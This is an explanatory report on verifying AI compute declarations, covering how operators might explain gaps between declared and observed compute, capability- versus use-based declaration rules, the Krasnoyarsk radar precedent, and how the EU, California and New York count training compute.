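# Explaining gaps between declared and observed AI compute: claims of idle chips, inference, research, failed runs and changed use

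## Why declared and observed AI compute can differ

AI compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Many proposals for governing AI would require the operator of a large computing facility to declare the facility and the biggest jobs it runs there. A separate body, the verifier, would check these declarations, partly by making its own estimate of the facility's capacity. A discrepancy is a gap between the compute the operator declared and the compute the verifier observed or inferred. It can result from a hidden project or from something harmless, such as low demand that leaves chips idle.

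An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. A cluster is a large set of these chips, normally linked so that they can share one job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common hardware owner or facility operator and hardware specialised for AI. These data centres are used mostly for training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference runs a model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP (arithmetic operations), and many proposed rules apply only above some threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

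### Correct and complete declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of declaration an operator would make. One lists the large clusters the operator owns. The other covers how it uses them, and is far more sensitive because it would include model weights, training and usage data, training code, and supporting records such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. The paper proposes that the verifier examine all this through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

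The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are correct and complete. Suppose an operator declares one training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run really took 9 × 10²⁵, the declaration is incorrect. If the figure is right but the operator also ran a second model on the same cluster and didn't declare it, the declaration is incomplete. Baker and colleagues divide incompleteness into undeclared uses of clusters that the verifier knows about and clusters that nobody declared. They treat an operator who reports honestly but breaks the rule as a separate case.

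A discrepancy at a known cluster is initially evidence that the operator's declarations are incomplete, because some computing capacity has no declared use. If the operator then explains the gap, for example by saying the chips were running weather models, that explanation is a new declaration, and the verifier must check whether it is correct. A false account of harmless work can hide a training run just as effectively as saying nothing, which is presumably why Baker and colleagues list non-AI uses of AI chips, along with training and inference, among the things whose accuracy a verifier may have to check. They add that a cheating operator will target the weakest check, so an operator could evade a regime that inspects declared training closely but accepts other explanations on trust by giving a false explanation.

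### The state of the proposals in late 2026

Some domestic rules, including the EU's AI Act, already take account of the size of a training run, but international rules are still only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four focus on verification methods and don't specify a limit.

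Published accounts of recent US-China talks on AI mention no duty to declare clusters or training runs. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). When their presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Donald Trump opposed global rules and Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). They agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

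Verification technology is not ready either. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the mechanisms the two countries could use together vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) found no consensus on whether verification features could be built into chips. Some experts estimated that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others considered it impossible. The report suggested starting with simpler methods, including self-reporting. The first real verification regime, if one comes, will therefore probably rely heavily on what operators declare and how they explain any gaps.

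### What a verifier can observe

A verifier would still have considerable evidence from chip sales and electricity use. Few firms make AI chips, which makes sales easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. A large cluster also draws a heavy, steady load from the grid, which a utility can see in its records, although a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter produces much the same pattern.

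Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate the number of chips in a building from satellite images. They identify the type of cooling equipment around the building and count the units and their fans. They use these to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and then how much power the computers draw. Finally, they work out which chips the owner probably installed and divide the power by the draw per chip, including overheads. The power estimate should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

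Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection of data centres reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and doubtful below that. The evidence for this threshold is a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

On-site inspectors could do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits where inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These visits require permission to enter the site but no new technology.

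All these methods measure hardware. A chip count, a power connection and a row of cooling fans can show what a cluster could do, but very little about what it did. Epoch AI's analysts concede that even a perfect analysis of a site may not tell them who uses it and in what proportion, because rental deals are often secret. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how someone uses it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more hopeful, and listed the allocation of compute between training and inference among the things a verifier could check now or soon. That may be true for a verifier with access to the machines and their records, but it seems optimistic for one observing from outside the site.

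Arms control is only a partial guide here. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for monitoring AI chips, compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But computing power has a much wider range of innocent uses than fissile material, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes, so an inspector learns less from finding a large cluster than from finding a stock of enriched uranium. Shavit also advises verifiers to plan for an operator that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can keep looking compliant, which requires having a good explanation ready.

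### A worked example

The compute that a cluster can deliver over a period is a product of four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the period in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the workload achieves.

Take a cluster of 50,000 H100 chips that a verifier watches for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of 40%, the cluster delivers

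50,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator has declared no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster like this would draw about 50 megawatts, so the verifier would have little trouble finding it. It would be harder to determine what the 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were used for.

Some of the gap could come from the verifier's own figures. If the chip count is inferred from cooling equipment and is off by a factor of 1.4, the total could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is still over the threshold, though barely at the lower end. The choice of H matters more. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second because it uses the peak for 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most leading training runs now use. With that figure, the formula gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ for the same cluster. A verifier and an operator who used different lines of the chip's data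 sheet would therefore disagree by a factor of two, even if neither was cheating.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers because no externally visible evidence determines it. If it is 26% instead of 40%, the total drops to 10²⁶ and the discrepancy disappears.

The operator does not have to account for all of the cluster's chip time. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for about 58 of the 90 days. If the operator can prove that 32 days' worth of chip time went to other work, too little remains for a run above the threshold, at least on this cluster and in this window. Adding up verified uses in this way is called compute accounting. The operator must account for more time if utilisation could have been higher. At 50%, the run would need only 47 days, so the operator would have to prove other work for 43. A cautious verifier should therefore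 assume the highest utilisation the operator could plausibly have achieved, rather than the industry average.

### The ladder of denials

The operator in the example can answer the verifier in five ways. In the second, third and fourth answers, the operator concedes what it denied in the previous one.

- The chips did not work. They stood idle for at least 32 of the 90 days, or for an equivalent share of the chips throughout, and the compute that the verifier inferred never took place.
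- The chips worked, but not on AI. They ran scientific computing, such as climate or fluid simulations.
- They worked on AI, but not on training. The operator was serving a finished model to its users. This is an entirely ordinary thing to do with a cluster: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to inference and to research and development. The same split here would leave under 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and research together, below the threshold.
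- They trained models, but no single run counts. The compute went on experiments, on several smaller runs, or on a run that failed. Epoch AI's earlier work gives this some support too, since it found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs.
- The cluster changed its purpose. The operator declared it truthfully for one use and later moved it to another. SpaceX, for instance, expanded its data centres rapidly and then reworked its business to rent part of the capacity to outside customers, Anthropic and Google among them.

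A change of purpose differs somewhat from the other explanations because the operator says its declaration was correct when made. The dispute is over when the operator had to tell the verifier about the change.

All five explanations are plausible, so the discrepancy is hard to interpret. Large AI companies do most of these things in a given year, often in the same building. An honest operator and a dishonest one would give the same answer, and the verifier can tell them apart only with evidence that a dishonest operator would find hard to produce.

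The evidence needed depends on the operator's explanation. A power meter can largely settle whether chips were idle. It is harder to tell whether a busy chip was training a model or serving one, because both are AI workloads that keep the hardware working. If the operator says that its training does not count, the two sides may agree on every physical fact and disagree only about what the rule means by a training run.

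Operators can also combine denials, and a real operator probably would. It might say that its chips were idle for ten days, ran inference for fifteen, and ran small experiments the rest of the time. This is legitimate as long as each claim covers different chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip in use, or available for use, for one hour). The verifier has to make sure that none of the 108 million chip-hours in the example is counted under two claims. If an operator first says the chips were idle and then, faced with the electricity bill, says they were serving customers during the same hours, the second claim may be true, but the first declaration was still incorrect.

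## Declaring what a cluster can do or what it did

Whether any of these answers helps the operator depends on what it had to declare. A capability-based rule covers what a cluster could do, so anyone who holds more than a certain amount of linked computing hardware must declare it. Under a use-based rule, the duty to declare comes from what the cluster did, usually a training run above some number of FLOP.

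An operator that declared nothing might later say its chips only served a finished model. If it only had to declare training runs, that explanation is a complete defence, provided it is true. It is no defence if the operator had to declare clusters, because it held the chips whatever they were running.

| Explanation | Failure to declare a cluster | Failure to declare a training run |
|---|---|---|
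| The chips were idle | No defence | Complete defence |
| They ran scientific computing | No defence | Complete defence |
| They ran inference | No defence | Complete defence |
| They did research, or the run failed | No defence | Depends on which computation the rule counts |
| The cluster changed its purpose | No defence | Covers only the time before training began |

An operator under a capability-based rule may still have to explain a discrepancy, but it will concern hardware. If the verifier counts 50,000 chips and the operator declared 30,000, the operator might say that the other 20,000 are broken, or that they are in a second building and form a separate cluster. Whether such an explanation holds depends on how the rule defines a cluster.

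### The US definitions

For a little over a year, US policy included both kinds of duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on their training of powerful general-purpose models. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to:

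- models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences;
- clusters in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI".

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. The higher networking threshold would exclude some clusters, but dropping the single-site requirement would include others, because an operator with fast links between two buildings could no longer treat each building as a separate cluster.

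The speed limit was imprecise because the order didn't specify which number format to use, or whether to count sparsity, a chip feature that skips zeros and so doubles the advertised speed. The 50,000 H100s in the worked example have a peak of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers (half the limit), 9.9 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers (1% below it), and about 2 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers and sparsity (twice the limit). The Commerce Department's version excluded sparsity, which would have put this cluster under the limit, but it didn't specify a number format either.

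For an operator with something to explain, the words "for training AI" matter more than the numbers because they can be read in two ways. They could describe how fast the hardware would run if someone trained a model on it, in which case a cluster that only does inference would count. They could also describe the cluster's purpose, in which case a company that only serves models could leave its cluster undeclared, and the rule would depend on use rather than capability. The first reading is more natural, because a "theoretical maximum" doesn't depend on how the hardware is used. But the Commerce Department repeated the phrase without defining it, so an operator with an undeclared inference cluster would have had good reason to argue for the second.

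The cluster limit was also high compared with the training threshold. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% utilisation, completes 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. An operator with a slightly smaller cluster could therefore complete a reportable run in about a month without having reported the cluster. The operator would still have to report the run, but the government would have no cluster declaration to prompt a check.

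A separate part of the order covered foreign customers of US cloud companies. By default, a customer's run was reportable only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the hardware conditions. Because a run had to meet both tests, one split across two data centres could fall outside the requirement, whatever its size.

The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would affect between zero and 15 companies. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the US, EU and UK approaches all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check.

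### The 16-chip line in the draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to declare every set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The US limit is several thousand times higher, equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s without sparsity.

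The draft also makes it harder to argue that some chips don't form a cluster. The US order required all of a shared site, fast networking and sufficient speed. Under the draft, chips belong together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work jointly. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough to form a cluster. Broken chips count as working until an international technical body has certified their destruction.

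Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by working out how long a violation would take. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s deliver

16 × (1,979 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate, someone with an undeclared set could exceed the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, a margin that the US limits did not leave.

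A later revision of the draft also counts memory, so it covers any set of chips whose speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) likewise recommends thresholds for both, because developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration.

An ownership cap, a limit on how much compute anyone may hold, would be stricter still. An operator who exceeded it could not excuse the excess by explaining what the chips were doing. The draft has no general ownership cap, and large data centres can stay privately owned as long as inspectors monitor them. Its closest provision allows the governing council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no country can build up a stockpile and then withdraw from the agreement.

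### The case for capability-based rules

Supporters of capability-based rules argue that outsiders can see a cluster's capacity but not its purpose, which the owner can change quickly. Evidence of use may reach a verifier too late or not at all, so they would base the duty to declare on the hardware.

The claim about visibility holds for large clusters but is doubtful for small ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether verifiers could find data centres with 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, they rely instead on sales records, interviews with technicians and police work. The claim therefore supports a limit like the American one much better than the one they propose.

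The claim that purpose is hidden is mostly true for now. Baker and colleagues outline several ways to check what chips are doing, using security features in the chips or separate monitoring devices, but they expect that operators could get around these methods until much more research is done.

The strongest argument for declaring hardware is that a cluster's use can change suddenly. A company can move chips from inference to training by loading different software, unless it has made them unfit for training. Building the cluster takes far longer, so the verifier gets a warning from a declaration of hardware that it can't get from a declaration of use.

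All this assumes that declaring places little burden on people who are doing nothing wrong. The Commerce Department estimated the total burden of its proposal at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected, which is trivial for firms of that size. A 16-chip limit would burden smaller owners more. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Under the draft, that lab's chips would have to go into a monitored facility, and their owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. The draft could also cover military and intelligence data centres with no connection to AI.

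Raising the limit would spare the university lab but allow larger clusters to stay just below it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so a verifier facing a determined state might have to monitor quite small data centres. Probably no limit would both exempt harmless users and remove the incentive to stay just under it.

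Critics can also rightly object that even a perfect register of clusters doesn't show what was trained, so verifiers shouldn't rely on one alone. A register is still worth having, because verifiers can't check the use of a cluster they don't know about.

### The case for use-based rules

One argument for use-based rules is that they target models, which may be dangerous, and leave alone clusters doing harmless work such as weather forecasting. Most AI chips do harmless work most of the time, so a rule about training runs interferes with far fewer people than a rule about what clusters can do. Another argument is that the developer knows how much compute its training took, so it can report the figure without much trouble.

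The first claim is mostly right, but other uses besides training could matter. Scher and colleagues worry that capable models could themselves do dangerous AI research, which would be inference. They consider its absence much harder to verify than the absence of new training. A rule limited to training runs would not cover such research.

The bigger problem is that the operator's knowledge doesn't help the verifier. Under a use-based rule, any explanation in which the chips did work other than training is a full defence, so a dishonest operator has several to choose from. The verifier must either find evidence of a training run or have the operator prove that there wasn't one, and neither is practical from outside the site.

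Timing is also a problem, because once a run is complete the operator can copy the model. The Commerce Department tried to deal with this by requiring companies to report runs they planned to carry out in the next six months. That helps with honest companies, but a verifier who can't observe a training run is even less able to observe a plan to start one.

### Capacity first, then use

The two kinds of rule largely make up for each other's weaknesses, so several proposals combine them, using a cluster's capacity to decide whether it must be declared and its use to decide what follows. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding facilities that couldn't support a large training run and then checking that the rest aren't running one. The draft agreement does the same in more detail. Its 16-chip limit determines the hardware that inspectors monitor, and its FLOP thresholds determine which work on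 that hardware needs approval or is forbidden.

The Commerce Department's proposal contained a mild version of this. After a company reported a cluster, the department would have had to ask about any training of powerful models, who held the resulting weights, and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with a large inference cluster could thus have explained its use as part of routine reporting, before anyone suspected it.

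In a combined system, an operator can no longer excuse an undeclared cluster by saying it was used for inference. The claim still matters a great deal, because it can keep the restrictions on training from applying. The verifier is also better able to check it, because monitoring begins when the operator declares the cluster, so there can be records from the period in question. A verifier who discovers a cluster after 90 days has to reconstruct what happened.

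The draft agreement also makes the operator bear the risk of inconclusive evidence. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has shown a violation. This is harsh on an honest operator with poor records. A government that finds it too harsh could keep the combined structure and choose a milder consequence, such as more frequent inspections.

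Combining the two rules seems better than using either alone, mainly because the verifier learns about the cluster before there is a gap to explain. It still leaves disputes over where to set the hardware limit and what counts as training.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over a similar explanation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited both countries' defences against nuclear missiles. Because a large radar deep inside a country could help direct such defences, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. It set no limit on radars for tracking objects in space.

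The Soviet Union then began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press report in the CIA's files, puts the site about 600 miles inside the Soviet border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The official American case was about hardware. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the US side called the radar a significant violation because of its location and orientation, and insisted that it be dismantled. In a 1987 report to Congress, which officials quoted in their answers to *Questions to the President From Senator Helms*, the US government said that all such radars had an "inherent capability" to track large numbers of objects accurately. Depending on their location and orientation, they could also help manage a missile defence.

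Because of the exemption for space tracking, the Americans also had to address the Soviet explanation, and they did so using the radar's design. According to Gertz in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a secret 1984 US report concluded that the station filled the last gap in Soviet radar coverage against incoming missiles and couldn't track space launches at all. Nobody could have settled the matter by observing the radar in use, because the Soviet Union never finished it. When Moscow let a US congressional team visit, the team filmed empty interiors, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

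The Soviet Union also accused the United States of a comparable breach with a new radar at Thule in Greenland, in the paper *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to turn the site into a space centre open to researchers from many countries. He was proposing to resolve a problem with what the site could do by changing what it was used for. According to the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, US officials would accept a space facility there only if the Soviets dismantled the radar first.

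By the end of 1986, Soviet officials had acknowledged internally that the radar station violated the ABM Treaty. Moscow stopped construction in October 1988. A year later, Shevardnadze publicly called the station "an open violation of ABM", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, and said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

The American argument worked because the hardware fitted one purpose much better than the other. That is rarely true of AI chips. The H100s in the worked example, for instance, can train a model or serve one. The closest equivalent to the radar's orientation is probably the network between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much more bandwidth than inference, so very fast links throughout a cluster are evidence against a claim that its owner built it only for inference. This evidence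 is fairly weak, since an honest company might pay for fast links in case it later wants to use the cluster for something else.

At least five years passed between the 1984 US report and the Soviet admission, even though the physical evidence was strong. The delay did limited damage because the radar was under construction for most of that time. The cluster in the worked example, however, could finish a run above the threshold in about two months.

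## Which computation counts toward a training threshold

A developer usually makes a model through several separate computations. It tests ideas on small models, generates training data, trains the main model for weeks or months, and then refines it, often with the help of other models. A rule that applies above a certain number of FLOP must therefore specify which of these computations to add together.

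Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that level or the company learns that it will. An operator that only rents out chips doesn't have to do the count. The Act has little detail on how to calculate the total, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on which computation to count and how to estimate it.

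These guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, so most arguments about which computation counts will probably take place in private.

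The counting rule appears not to have changed since July 2025. In late August 2026, the European Commission still had the original documents on its website. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how companies count compute. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as the technology develops.

### What the EU counts

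As a general rule, a company should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That always includes compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, therefore counts, as does later fine-tuning on smaller, more selective data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, also changes the parameters. Much of its compute can go into producing the attempts. The annex doesn't discuss this compute separately, but the general rule seems to cover it, because the training requires those attempts.

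The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which are training examples produced by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. The developer must add up the forward passes, the computations that turn a model's input into its output, even for data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it couldn't have selected those 10 without generating the rest.

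Generating text is inference even when the text is later used to train a model, so an operator that truthfully reports running inference on its chips may still have to count some of that work toward a training run. The verifier has to ask how the outputs were used.

If a developer merges or averages the parameters of several models, or starts training from a model it already has, the compute that went into those models also counts toward the new one. So a company can't reset its total by stopping a run and starting another from the same parameters.

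All this applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose starting at 10²³ FLOP. For that lower threshold, a company counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so the dispute over synthetic data concerns the largest models.

### What the EU leaves out

The annex gives six examples of compute that a company need not count:

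- **Public synthetic data.** Developers may be unable to distinguish these from other public data.
- **Evaluations.** This covers purely diagnostic work, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- **Exploratory research.** The exemption applies when the work improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. It also covers failed experiments in synthetic data whose results the developer discards.
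- **Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count toward the student.
- **Auxiliary models.** These include reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The exemption covers the compute used to train them.
- **Recomputed activations.** Chips can save memory by deleting intermediate results and calculating them again later.

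Some of these exemptions fit the general rule poorly. The compute used to train a teacher model is exempt, even though the teacher plainly contributes to its student's capabilities. The best argument for this exemption may be that the teacher has its own compute total, which a company training a large teacher must still check against the threshold. The exemption covers only the teacher's training, so compute used to generate private text from the teacher for the student to learn from still counts.

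The compute used to generate discarded data counts toward a training threshold only if the developer uses other data from the same batch. If the developer uses 10 samples out of 100, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the experiment fails and the developer uses none, none of it counts. A verifier can't tell which case applies from the generation job alone, and would also need to know which data went into the final model.

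The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" could also exclude automated research from the exemption. Read literally, the exemption wouldn't apply if an AI system ran the experiments, interpreted the results and changed the training method itself, although the same experiments would be exempt if a human researcher had drawn the same conclusion. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but an operator that automates its research can't be sure its experiments are exempt.

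### Estimating the total

Companies can choose their estimation method, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method uses the formula from the earlier cluster example, C = N × L × H × U. One example in the annex is a language model that used 370,000 H100-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The architecture-based method starts from the model instead of the chips. For many large language models, the Commission gives the approximation

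C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating text requires only forward passes, so the multiplier falls to about 2.

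The two methods can give different answers for the same run. If a developer recomputes all its activations, the chips repeat the forward pass and do about a third more arithmetic. A verifier measuring the chips' total activity could then find 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that the developer correctly declares as 6 × 10²⁵.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An operator that trained with 8-bit numbers therefore can't use one excuse from the earlier example, that each operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. The verifier still needs the operator's records to find out which format the operator used.

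A company's estimate must, in its own best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and the company must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. This margin is sensible because a company may have to make the estimate before training ends, but it's wide compared with the differences that can decide a case. If a company reports 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 10.4 × 10²⁵. Under a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶, a careful verifier would want to see the calculations behind any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁵.

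### California and New York

Two US states have much shorter definitions. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to "frontier models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* both use this wording.

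New York's definition used to be quite different. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original required a model to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate had told developers to calculate this cost from average US cloud prices at the start of training.

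Operators could also have used the law's $100 million cost test to explain a large run. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, but less than $100 million below about $1.42 an hour. A fall in rental prices could therefore have taken a run outside the law without any change in the model.

The original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text, has no such provision, so a distilled model now falls within the definition only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

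Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, evaluations, reward models or exploratory research. The statutes list what the total "shall include", which sets a minimum, so it could be argued that other work counts too. The definitions also give no estimation method or margin of error. An operator might reasonably leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data in California but include it in the EU, and so report different totals for the same model.

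The rules also differ for companies that build on someone else's model. In the EU, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The states set no such fraction and define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ test. That definition probably excludes a company that makes small changes to another company's very large model, but it could be clearer.

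California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition. It has to consider how easily outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis records that legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

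### The dispute over synthetic data

The most contested item in the EU's count is the compute used to generate private synthetic data. When the Commission consulted on a draft in 2025, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked it to drop the requirement to count this compute. The paper argued that this compute has no direct connection to the data that end up in a large training run. It also argued that developers are unlikely to use an entire synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the portion they do use is "technically infeasible".

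The Commission kept the requirement to count synthetic data generation, although it changed other parts of the draft. For example, it raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10²² FLOP, the figure Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists for the draft, to 10²³. It had a strong legal reason to keep the requirement, because one of the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) names synthetic data generation among the activities to include. There is also a practical reason, since a developer can improve a model by training it for longer or by spending the same compute on better data. A rule that counted only training would miss much of the investment in better data.

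The Commission counts discarded samples as well as the ones developers use, so a developer can add up the computation for the whole generation job. This weakens the industry objection, because the developer doesn't have to trace each used sample back to the computation that produced it. The developer needs to know roughly how many tokens the job produced and how large the generating model was. For instance, if a model with a trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, the forward passes take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

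This doesn't answer the objection completely. Several teams may have generated a dataset over many years without keeping records, or a developer may have bought the data from a company that won't disclose the size of its model. It would then be difficult to estimate the compute to within 30%. These seem like reasons to require better records in future and accept rougher estimates for old data, rather than to exclude all synthetic data.

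If an operator trains three models on one private dataset, the guidelines appear to count the compute used to produce that dataset toward all three. The declared totals could then add up to more compute than the cluster delivered. To account for the cluster's compute, the verifier should therefore add up chip-hours rather than model totals.

### A worked count

Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adopts the EU's list. An operator has trained one main model on a cluster that also did the supporting work shown below. The hypothetical figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

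| Work on the cluster | Compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counted | Counted |
| Reward model | 0.5 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Teacher model | 5 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | 8 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
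| Evaluations | 0.5 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned earlier run | 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
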